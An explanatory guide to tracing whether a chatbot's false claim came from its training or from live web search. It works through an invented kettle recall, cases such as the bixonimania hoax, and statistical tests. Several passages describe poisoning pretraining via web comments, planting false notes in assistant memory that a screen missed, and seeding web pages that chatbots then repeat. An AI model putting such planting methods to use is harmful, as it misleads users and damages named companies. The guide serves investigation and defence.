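# Telling whether a language model's false claim came from its training or from live retrieval

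## How a false claim gets into a model's answer

A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. Its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they store whatever the model has kept of its training text in a form people can't read. The context is all the text available to the model when it answers: the deployer's instructions, the conversation so far, any saved memory, and any documents a web search has just retrieved.

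A false claim in a model's answer can come from the model's training or from live retrieval, and it usually looks the same either way. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, call these two kinds of knowledge parametric and contextual, respectively. Parametric contamination is a false claim stored in the weights through pretraining or fine-tuning. Retrieval-time contamination is a false claim that enters the answer from a document fetched while the model is answering.

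The difference matters for repair, because blocking a web page won't remove a claim from the model's weights, and the page will still be wrong after the model is retrained. It may also matter for liability, since the page's writer, the model's trainer and the chatbot's deployer are often different parties. In a case that Brink and colleagues recount, Air Canada was held responsible as the deployer after its chatbot promised a refund under a rule that never existed.

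### One false claim and its ways in

Suppose that a company called Tarnwick sells electric kettles and has never recalled one. A customer asks a chatbot whether Tarnwick's kettles are safe, and the reply mentions that Tarnwick recalled its T2 model in March 2024 after a kitchen fire. (Tarnwick, the kettle and the fire are inventions for this example.)

Perhaps somebody posted the recall story in the comments under many product reviews, and the comments ended up in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text scraped from the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely that is in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They looked for comment sections in a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and ran simulated comments through the text extraction and quality filters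 of an open training pipeline. For a page picked at random, the chance that an attacker could post there and that the comment would then reach the training set was a little over one in a thousand, which is larger than Wikipedia's share of the same corpus. Small models trained on such comments favoured whichever company the comments praised, though in the larger of these models most of that preference disappeared during instruction tuning, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The study measured preferences between companies such as Boeing and Airbus, and a flat assertion about a recall may behave differently.

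Training also continues after pretraining. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on its own support tickets may include one in which a confused employee mentions the T2 recall. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reproduces this kind of later training under controlled conditions. It continues training a finished model on statements about a narrow set of facts, and varies the share of false versions from 10% to 100%. A model counts as believing the false version if it prefers the false continuation of a prompt to the true one. This is a thin notion of belief, but experimenters can track it from one stage of training to the next, and further training on falsehoods does change it.

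The claim can also reach the answer without training or search. An employee of the company that deploys the chatbot may have pasted the recall into its standing instructions. The assistant may also keep notes between conversations, including one saved last month from a forum post that mentions the fire. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted plainly worded false statements of this kind in an assistant's memory. A screening system that was good at catching hidden instructions refused none of them, because the only thing wrong with them was that they were false, and they came back in later sessions. Standing instructions and saved notes are part of the context, but web search did not fetch them for this answer, so turning it off does not remove them.

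The quickest way for a false claim to get into a model's answer is through a newly published web page. In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a blog post ranking tech reporters by their hot-dog eating. He put himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. Futurism reported that less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude was not. Developers do not retrain and release a model overnight, so the post almost certainly reached those answers through search. People still confuse this route with training. For example, Schneier on Security's discussion of the stunt is titled *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026).

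### What happens between the question and the answer

A chatbot with search available does not always search. Google says Gemini analyses the prompt and determines whether a search would improve the answer. OpenAI also leaves the choice to the model, except on an older interface where the search model always retrieves something first. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for Claude, the model searches for recent events, current prices and facts about companies or products that may have changed, and answers directly from established knowledge. So the question about Tarnwick's safety record would probably trigger a search, while a question about how kettle thermostats work probably would not. If the model doesn't search, a mistake in its answer can't have come from a web page fetched for that answer.

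If the model does search, its query may differ from what the customer typed. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries and may draw on saved memories. For example, if a user who once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT searches for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco. In the same way, a saved note about a fire could turn a general question about kettles into a search for "Tarnwick T2 recall", the search most likely to find the bad page. In Microsoft's simplest mode, the user's question goes to the search tool unchanged, whereas its reasoning models search, review the results, and decide whether to search again.

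Retrieval returns snippets or whole pages, some of which may not reach the model's context. The basic version of Claude's tool puts every result into the context. In newer versions, the model first writes code to filter the results, and only what passes the filter enters the context. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites. Live retrieval can also return outdated pages. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, by default serves both searches and pages from a stored snapshot of the web, so Tarnwick could get the false page taken down on Monday and still find its claim in an answer on Tuesday.

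Then the model writes. With $\theta$ for the weights, $C$ for the context and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer already written, the probability of the next token is

$$p_\theta(y_t \mid C,\, y_{<t}).$$

Both $\theta$ and $C$ enter the calculation of every token. Even copying a sentence off a page takes the weights, and even a fact recalled from training comes out in response to a context. The formula has no separate term for things read and things remembered, and the finished text carries no label saying which of them did more of the work. (Citations look like such a label, but they are part of the output too.)

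### False claims that no source contains

A model can make a false claim that was never written down before. A synthesis error is a false claim the model makes by wrongly combining sources, none of which states it. Suppose a search finds two accurate pages. One describes a parts maker's thermostat recall in March 2024, and the other identifies that maker as Tarnwick's thermostat supplier. The model combines them and reports that Tarnwick recalled a kettle. An investigator may never find a page that reports this recall.

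A model may also have guessed or accepted a false premise in the question. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a paperweight company called Xarumei, put up a website for it, and asked eight AI products 56 questions built on false premises. Makosiewicz had not yet planted any false stories about the company online. When asked why everyone on X was praising the paperweights, Microsoft's Copilot credited their craftsmanship, symbolism and scarcity, though no such posts existed. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, partly because it confused the company with the phone maker Xiaomi. Two ChatGPT models answered 53 or 54 of the 56 correctly.

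Makosiewicz then published three false accounts of the company that contradicted one another, and asked the same questions again. Gemini, which had earlier doubted that Xarumei existed, now said it was in Portland and gave a founder's name that came from one of the planted pages. The errors before the planting were guesses, and this one was retrieval-time contamination, but a reader who saw only the answers could not have told them apart. The planted pages did not account for every false claim, since one model also described a Black Friday sales surge of about 230% that did not appear in anything Makosiewicz had published.

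Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells tools for monitoring what AI products write about brands and so has an interest in alarming results. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, also criticised the test for leading questions such as "I keep hearing Xarumei is facing a lawsuit. Is that still true?" This seems a fair criticism of the error rates, because most customers don't ask questions that way. But leading questions still matter for tracing a claim, because the customer who asks one puts the claim into the model's context.

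### Supporting an answer and causing it

Suppose the reply about the recall comes with a link, and the linked page does contain the recall. The model may still have got the claim from somewhere else. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds a source that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds a source that led the model to produce it. A page can support a statement without having led the model to produce it, and vice versa.

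In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers Berlin and cites a document that contains that fact, but it would have answered Berlin anyway and only looked through the documents for one that agreed. They call this post-rationalization. Since the cited document is the same in both cases, checking the citation against it cannot distinguish a faithful citation from a post-rationalized one.

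An experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows that a model's citation can change while its answer stays the same. A model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode that has no connection to Ledger, and ran the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the Ledger article was still in the context. This happened to roughly one claim in seven on two of their three Wikipedia-based question sets, and to about 3% of claims on a set built from other web pages. The experiment used small open models with about seven billion parameters, working from five fixed passages, so these rates can't be applied to current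 commercial chatbots.

A passage can also cause a claim without supporting it. *ContextCite* (2024) points out that when a model has misread something in its context, a search for supporting sources may find nothing, while a search for causes would find the misread passage. The two thermostat pages together produced the claim that Tarnwick recalled a kettle, though neither supports it.

### The removal question

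The test of a suspected source is therefore whether the claim would still appear if that source were removed and nothing else changed. Germain unintentionally ran a rough version of this test. When some of the chatbots' answers included a caveat that the hot-dog ranking might be a joke, he added a line to the post saying it was not satire, and the caveats seem to have disappeared.

A model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so the result is a difference between two rates. For a document $d$ in the context $C$,

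$$\Delta(d) = P(\text{claim} \mid C) - P(\text{claim} \mid C \text{ without } d).$$

If the recall appears in 18 of 20 answers with the page present and in 2 of 20 without it, the page's estimated effect is 0.8, and the page caused most of the appearances. Keeping all else the same is harder than it looks, because a model that doesn't get the page may search again and find a copy.

Removing a claim from the weights is mostly a thought experiment, because outsiders cannot remove a single claim from a commercial model. They can only use substitutes, such as an older model whose training data did not include it. The thought experiment is still useful because it reveals cases in which "the page or the weights?" has no single answer. Suppose the recall did appear in the answer when the model had both the page and whatever its training had left in the weights. Would it still have appeared without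 one or both?

| Weights alone | Page alone | Neither | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | Recall | No recall | The page caused the claim |
| Recall | No recall | No recall | The weights caused the claim |
| Recall | Recall | No recall | Either source would have sufficed |
| No recall | No recall | No recall | Both sources were needed |
| Recall | Recall | Recall | Neither was needed: suspect a guess, a leading question, an instruction or a saved note |

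A false claim is over-determined when the model's memory and a retrieved page would each have been enough to produce it. If a tester removes only the page, the model can still recall the claim, and if the tester removes only the memory from the weights, the model can still read the claim on the page. Each source therefore seems to have made no difference, and the tester has to remove both to see that they mattered. This is probably not rare. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that the documents a system retrieves often overlap with those its model trained on, so reading and remembering can produce identical text. An old rumour that many sites have copied is likely to be in both the training data and the retrieved pages. The same problem arises within the context when five news sites reprint one press release, because removing any one copy changes nothing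 and the tester has to remove all five.

A false claim can also depend on both training and retrieval, which is easier to overlook. Suppose a retrieved page falsely reports that the T2's maker recalled it, but doesn't name the company. The model learned in training, correctly, that the T2 is a Tarnwick kettle, so it answers that Tarnwick recalled the T2. It needed the page for the recall and its training for the company's name, but only the page contained false information.

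## Recording the case and dating the claim

An investigator should save the original answer before testing anything, because the same question may get a different answer an hour later. If a customer tells Tarnwick about the false recall, the company should ask for:

- the exact prompt, everything earlier in the conversation, and the full answer with its links
- the product, the model version and the subscription plan
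- the date, the time and the user's location, since search results vary from place to place
- any saved memory and custom instructions on the account
- whether a search ran, and which queries it used, if the product shows them
- the address of every cited page, and an archived copy made the same day

The model version is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to ChatGPT's models in March 2026, including two updates to GPT-5.3 Instant that left its name unchanged. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models that month, old conversations automatically continued on newer models, so anyone who reopened one and repeated the question was asking a different model. Paid users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got a smaller model instead.

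According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the memories behind an answer appear only in the user's own account, not in a chat the user shares. If a customer sends Tarnwick a share link, it will therefore leave out any saved note about the fire, but a screenshot from the customer's account would include it. The customer can also repeat the question in a temporary chat, which doesn't use memory.

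Web pages change too. Germain edited his hot-dog post partway through his experiment, and someone who found only the final version wouldn't know what the earlier answers were based on. If the product doesn't display its searches, the record should include that fact, because an answer without links may still have come from a search.

### Who can run which test

Most people who investigate a false claim have much less access than the developer. An API customer, who pays to send questions to a model through the developer's programming interface, can usually choose the model version and the tools. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights. The last column of the table assumes that the developer has the weights and the training data.

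| Test | Member of the public | API customer | Developer with the weights | Developer with the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date the claim | Yes, from the stated cutoff | Yes, for a fixed version | Yes | Yes, from the newest training document |
| Compare search on and off | If the product has a switch | Yes | Yes, with a search system | Yes, with a search system |
| Check the cited pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
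| Remove or alter a document | Roughly, by pasting pages into a chat | Yes, by supplying the documents | Yes | Yes |
| Read the model's internal state | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data | Public archives only | Public archives only | Public archives only | Yes |

A model can also remain available through the API after it is removed from the chatbot. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it in the API, where customers could still test it. An API test doesn't reproduce the chatbot's own standing instructions, memory and search settings, though, so it is a better guide to what the weights contain than to what a particular user's search returned.

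### The date test

If a claim first appeared after a model's last training data, the model can't have learned it in training. It must have come from the context, or the model must have made it up. An older claim could have arisen in any of these three ways. Dating the claim can therefore rule out training, but it can't show that training was responsible.

The date that matters is when somebody first made the claim. The story dates Tarnwick's recall to March 2024, but suppose its earliest copy is from 10 May 2026. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) lists cutoffs, the dates at which developers say their models' knowledge ends: 30 April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 18 May for GPT-6 Luna, and June for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If those dates are right, GPT-6 Astra can't have learned the story in training, but the other two might have.

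The same reasoning applies to published tests of chatbots. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, on 30 questions for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The questions covered false stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. A model with an April 2026 cutoff could have learned the oldest stories in training but not the newest, so a single error rate for all 30 questions may combine errors from training with errors from retrieval.

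A model's cutoff shows in its behaviour. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared forecasts on questions from before and after each model's cutoff, with the models told to answer the earlier ones as if they didn't know the outcome. It scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged 0.11 before their cutoffs and 0.24 after, while human forecasters scored about the same on both sets. The jump came at September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so it probably didn't happen just because the later questions were harder.

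### How the date test goes wrong

The cutoff may be unknown. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 has no publicly stated cutoff. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. BGR's *GPT-4o Is The Best ChatGPT Model, But It Has One Weakness* reports that when GPT-4o came out in May 2024, it told a journalist its cutoff was September 2021 on Monday and May 2023 on Friday. OpenAI later gave the date as November 2023.

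Researchers can also estimate a cutoff from what the model knows. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked more than 30 models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the drop came at September 2023, though OpenAI states a cutoff of July 2024 and the model itself gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, which may correspond to different stages of training.

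A drop like this shows where a model's knowledge thins out, but the training data may still include a few later documents, so the date test should use the latest plausible date. Even the developer's date can be too early. OpenAI gave September 2021 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Pęzik and colleagues found a second drop in April 2022, so the training data seems to include some information about the months between. For an open-weight model, they treat the release date as a hard limit. A model available only through its developer has no such limit, because the developer can keep changing it.

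In January 2025, OpenAI moved GPT-4o's training cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 without changing the model's name. A false claim first published in March 2024 was therefore too recent to be in the training data of the GPT-4o in use in December 2024, but could have been in that of the version in use by February 2025. OpenAI announced that change, but its note on an August 2024 update to the same model gives no dates and mentions only "adding good data, removing bad data" and similar work.

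Later fine-tuning can also add newer claims. Li and colleagues caution that a published cutoff doesn't rule out exposure through post-training data. If a retailer fine-tunes a model on its support tickets from September 2026, the model could learn a claim from that month, whatever cutoff the original developer gives.

The claim itself can also be hard to date. When Li and colleagues looked for biomedical studies that were too new for the models to know, they had to drop 95 candidates because earlier preprints existed. They also found that the dates in research databases were unreliable. A rumour is harder to date than a paper, since it may have begun in a deleted post or as a story about another company's kettle. Dating the most specific detail helps. "Tarnwick kettles are dangerous" may be a complaint from 2019, while the T2 model and the kitchen fire may first appear together in 2026.

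Specific details also help rule out lucky guesses. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 papers published after its cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet it matched the direction and statistical significance of 83% of those that had found an effect. On Pęzik and colleagues' harder news questions, one model got full marks on 20 of the 252 about events after its cutoff, and they attributed such scores to guessing or marking errors. So if GPT-6 Astra reports only that Tarnwick has recalled a kettle, it may have guessed, but if it also names the T2, the month and the fire, all from a story newer than its training, it probably got them from its context.

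### Bixonimania

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition to see whether language models would repeat it. They called it bixonimania and blamed it on blue light from screens. The first blog post appeared on 16 March 2024, and two fake studies followed on a preprint server on 26 April and 6 May. At least one stated that the entire paper was made up. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on that report, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were treating the disease as real in April 2024.

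Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had planted the word where Common Crawl would collect it. But the oldest post was only about six weeks old at the end of April, which is very little time to train and release a model. Baack (2024) also points out in *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* that Common Crawl covers much less of the web than people assume, so a page can be online without being in anyone's training data. Osmanovic Thunström also mentions that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet, and this seems the better explanation for the earliest answers, though how much better depends on the product.

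Heilig's *BIXONIMANIA & CO* dates the answer from Perplexity, an AI search engine, to 27 April 2024, the day after the first preprint appeared. La Nación (2026) reports that Perplexity put the prevalence at one person in 90,000. The name "bixonimania" almost certainly came from a search or from the user's question. The figure could have come from a planted page, or the model could have invented it. The preprint server has since removed both studies, so an investigator would need archived copies to find out which.

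Copilot could search too. Windows Central's *The latest ChatGPT feature rolling out brings it closer to Bing Chat* describes how Copilot's predecessor, Bing Chat, already combined current Bing results with GPT-4. However, Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", which a model could write about any disease name a user typed in. Some of the prompts named the disease. If this was one of them, the answer may have been a guess that was not based on the planted pages.

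Gemini's answer is more informative because it gave a cause, excessive exposure to blue light. If the prompt contained only the name, or only a description of eyelids discoloured by blue light, Gemini had to get the missing detail elsewhere, and the dates suggest it came from search. If the prompt contained both, Gemini could have taken them from there. Smithsonian magazine doesn't give the exact prompt or report whether Gemini searched.

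Whether ChatGPT could have retrieved "bixonimania" from the web depends on the user's account. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* says that free users first got answers from the web with GPT-4o, and OpenAI's *Spring Update* (2024) dates that launch to 13 May. Before then, free users had GPT-3.5, whose training data ended about two years before the word was invented. In April 2024, ChatGPT could therefore have used the word with a free user only if the user had entered it first, but with a subscriber who had browsing, it could also have found the word on a web page. ChatGPT reportedly told users whether their symptoms might mean that they had bixonimania, as one would expect if they had asked about it by name.

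By 2025, the dates do little to show whether a claim came from training or live retrieval. GPT-4o's new cutoff of June 2024 was late enough to include the blog posts and both preprints. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) became another source when it cited the fake research in a peer-reviewed journal in November 2024. The journal retracted the paper only in 2026. Osmanovic Thunström describes conversations in which she gave only symptoms, and the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies before bixonimania. She had not supplied the name, so it must have come from training or from search, but nobody can tell which without the dates and model versions.

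In March 2026, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* recounts that a few days later it said the disease was real. OpenAI made five changes to ChatGPT's models that March. The reversal may have come from a different model, different search results or chance, and a record of the model version and the searches would have narrowed down the cause.

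### Asking before and after a fact-check

A published correction gives the investigator a second date to use. Suppose a model repeats a claim on Monday, a fact-check appears on Wednesday, and the same version of the model rejects the claim on Thursday. Its weights haven't changed, so the new answer probably reflects the fact-check, unless it is chance variation. If the model still repeats the claim on Thursday, the investigator can conclude much less, because the model may not have searched or may not have found the correction.

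Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it published articles about them. It lists 39 major errors, 33 from before the articles and six from after. In five of the six, the model repeated a mistake it had made before the article came out. For example, Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

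The fall from 33 errors to six isn't enough to show that the chatbots had found the fact-checks. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked in each round, so error rates can't be calculated. It also doesn't report whether search was on. Many of the errors involved pictures or videos, which a model can misinterpret without repeating anyone's false claim.

The date test still helps with some of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash mistook a video of a September 2025 march for one of a May 2026 march. Google gives that model's cutoff as January 2025, so it is unlikely to have learned about either march in training. The error may have come from a web page, or the model may have guessed from the video and the question. The one new error in the second round was Grok's statement that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. This was true until Mamdani took office, so Grok may have been repeating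 training data that had gone out of date.

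## Comparing answers with search on and search off

If a claim is older than a model's training cutoff, the model could have got it from training or from search. The investigator can ask the model the same question with web search on and with it off, and count how often the claim appears each way. Turning search off removes every retrieved page at once, so the comparison works even when several sites carry the same story, but it can't show which of them the model relied on.

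### Setting up the comparison

Both sets of answers should come from the same version of the model, which isn't always possible. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with and without search using two separate OpenAI releases, a standard model from November 2024 and a search model from March 2025. With Google's Gemini, they could turn search on and off for a single model. API customers can usually turn search off for a given model by leaving the search tool out of the request.

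If a chatbot has no switch for turning search off, the user can ask it not to search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces instructions extracted from GPT-5.3-Chat, one of which forbids it from using the web tool if the user asks it not to access the web. Asking is a weaker test than using a switch, because the model may not comply and the request changes the prompt.

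Each question should go into a new conversation, with saved memory off and the same standing instructions in both conditions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, had trouble making this comparison when they tested five commercial models with and without search. Three of the models answered in one step without search but in two steps with it, because a second call converted the first answer into a multiple-choice response. Claude 3.5 Haiku often searched and then chose "not enough information", and its output sometimes stated that the date in the question was in the future. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suspect that their own software lost the search results.

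The required answer format also affects the results. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed false claims 17.5 percentage points less often when it had to end with a fixed verdict line than when it answered in ordinary prose. An investigator who wants to know what customers see should let the model answer in prose.

The questions should include both neutral and leading wordings. NPR asked about each of its 15 false stories both ways, roughly "did this happen?" and "why did this happen?" It also helps to ask an open question that doesn't mention the claim, such as "Are Tarnwick's kettles safe?" If the model brings up the recall by itself, it can't be agreeing with the user.

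Small changes in wording can also determine whether a model searches. When Pathirage and Srijomkwan asked about news from November 2025, GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the questions that contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", and on 82% of the others. For Mistral Small, the figures were 34% and 2%. A tester who adds "currently" to a customer's question may therefore trigger a search that the customer's original wording did not.

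The tester should collect many answers on the same day, alternating between search on and search off, so that a change in the web or the product affects both conditions equally.

Finally, the tester needs a log of whether a search ran, which queries the model used, and which pages it opened. The log should include the raw output. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's software recorded a Gemini search whenever the response contained any candidate answer, so it recorded one for all 400 questions. They hadn't kept the raw responses, so they couldn't correct the error.

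A record that a search ran can be misleading even when it is correct. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over in March, but Luna said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's site. It had searched once and received 18 results, but opened none of them.

### Placebo claims

A model may repeat the Tarnwick T2 recall only because the question mentions it. To check for this, the tester can ask about a placebo claim, which is a false claim the tester has just invented and the model cannot have encountered. For example, the tester might ask why Tarnwick recalled its K4 kettle in June 2023 after a lid came loose. If the model explains the K4 recall as readily as the T2 recall, its answers about the T2 are not evidence that it read or remembered anything.

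Models often repeat false details they are given. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues added one invented detail to each of a set of physician-checked clinical cases. Under the default instructions, six models repeated or elaborated on the detail in 50% to 82.7% of their outputs. A prompt designed to prevent this reduced the rate, but not to zero.

Search doesn't necessarily stop a model from accepting a false premise. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that when questions about the news contained false premises, GPT-5 accepted them 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. The models tended to treat the premise as fact and then look for material consistent with it. The tester therefore needs placebo results with search on as well as off.

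A good placebo is as specific and as plausible as the real claim. For example, a claim about a kitchen fire should not be compared with one about a kettle that explodes on Christmas Day. The tester should check that nobody has published anything similar and keep the placebo off the web until testing is over. True claims are also useful, because a model that rejects everything would otherwise seem good at spotting falsehoods. Walters and colleagues therefore paired each outdated claim with its current version.

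### The four outcomes

In this table, "yes" means that the claim appears clearly more often than a placebo does.

| With search | Without search | What the investigator can infer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model doesn't need a web page to make the claim | It may be guessing, and a page may also have been enough |
| Yes | No | The claim depends on something the model retrieved | The page may supply only part of the claim, or the model may simply decline to answer without search |
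| No | Yes | The model can make the claim unaided, and search usually prevents it | The original answer may have come from a run without a search |
| No | No | The test hasn't reproduced the claim | The page, the model or the user's saved memory may have changed, or the claim may be rare |

A claim that appears without search isn't necessarily in the weights, even if it is correct and detailed. Walters and colleagues disabled search and asked Luna about facts that had changed after its training cutoff. Luna gave a definite answer to 103 open questions, and 24 of those answers were current, so it must have inferred or guessed them. When a claim appears with search both on and off, the comparison can't show whether the retrieved page would have been enough to produce it, because the model has the same weights both times. If an older model, whose training ended before the claim existed, makes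 the claim only with search on, then the web is enough to produce it.

The clearest sign that a false claim came from retrieval is that it appears only with search on, as long as the model also answers the question with search off. If the model says only that it has no information, it may still have learned some of the claim from training. The tester should therefore count refusals separately from denials.

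Walters and colleagues found that with search, one model endorsed fewer outdated claims and another endorsed more. They took 50 footballers and basketball players who had changed clubs in 2026 and presented the old club as current. Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed 25 of the 50 claims with no evidence and 14 when it could search. It had apparently learned the old clubs in training, and search corrected some of these errors. Alibaba's much smaller qwen3-8b endorsed one of 50 with no evidence and 16 of 49 with search. Many of the search results were out of date, with the old club appearing in the snippets for 33 of 47 players, so search was probably the source of most of qwen3-8b's errors. However, the models could also answer that they couldn't verify a claim, so qwen3-8b may have weakly learned some of the old clubs in training but endorsed them only when it could search.

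### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented. Suppose Tarnwick writes 60 different questions, 20 in each wording, and asks the same model each one once with search on and once with search off. It does the same for the K4 placebo, except in the open questions, which mention no recall.

| Wording | T2 recall, search on | T2 recall, search off | Placebo, search on | Placebo, search off |
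|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Neutral | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leading | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The T2 recall appears in 33 of 60 answers with search (55%) and 9 of 60 without (15%), a difference of 40 percentage points. Each question was asked both ways, so the answers form pairs. Suppose the recall appears in both answers for 6 questions, only with search for 27, only without search for 3, and in neither for 24.

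Let $b$ be the number of questions on which the claim appears only with search, $c$ the number on which it appears only without, and $n$ the number of questions. The estimated difference and its standard error are

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

With $b=27$, $c=3$ and $n=60$, the difference is 0.40 and the standard error is about 0.075. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from 0.25 to 0.55.

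McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no results, uses only the 30 questions on which the two answers differ. If search made no difference, each of those questions would be equally likely to go in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 27 to 3 would then be about 0.000008, so chance is a very poor explanation for it.

With search off, leading questions produced the T2 recall 8 times and the placebo, an invented K4 recall, 7 times, so nearly all of those answers can be explained by the model agreeing with the question. Open questions never produced the T2 recall with search off. Tarnwick should conclude that the model is getting the story from the web and that there is no good evidence of it in the weights. The story could still be in the weights, though, because a model that volunteered the recall 14% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance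 of never doing so in 20 tries.

This calculation treats the 60 questions as independent. If Tarnwick had asked five questions 12 times each, answers to the same question would tend to be similar, and the interval would be too narrow. Tarnwick should then calculate the difference for each question and compare those differences. In either case, the result holds only for the web as it was on the day of the test.

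### Kale's 783 questions

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked four models 783 ordinary factual questions, first with search off and then with it on. All the questions concerned facts from before the models' cutoffs, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996, so the models could in principle answer from memory. With search on, a model could search up to twice but didn't have to. Kale ran the tests for the current version of the study in August 2026.

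| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% |

All four models did better with search, and the smaller ones gained most. But search can introduce some errors even when it improves results on average, so Kale also counted how individual answers changed on questions where the model chose to search.

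| Without search → with search | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 218 | 210 |
| Wrong → right | 246 | 295 |
| Right → wrong | 26 | 33 |
| Wrong → wrong | 117 | 143 |

Claude Haiku's counts are consistent with its overall accuracy. GPT-5-mini's counts are slightly inconsistent, because they imply at most 82% accuracy with search, even if it got every unsearched question right, but the reported figure is 85%. The discrepancies are much larger in the corresponding tables for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, so this section doesn't rely on either table. GPT-5's table implies at most 47% accuracy without search, but Kale reports 75.5%.

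Someone looking for retrieval-time contamination would start with the 26 and 33 answers that went from right to wrong. These are only candidates, because Kale asked each question once in each condition and some of the changes may be due to chance.

The wrong-to-wrong answers are a bigger group and harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini got 143 questions wrong after searching, and it had also got 117 of those wrong without search. The weights may not be to blame for all 117, because the wrong answers with and without search may differ. On the Mozambique question, one model with search answered Samora Machel and cited a 1975 *New York Times* article. The correct answer was Joaquim Chissano. If the model also answered Machel without search, the article wasn't needed for the mistake. If it gave a third name without search, the article probably caused the new error. A table of right and wrong answers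 would look the same in both cases, so an investigator should record whether each answer contains the particular false claim and keep the wording of the wrong answers.

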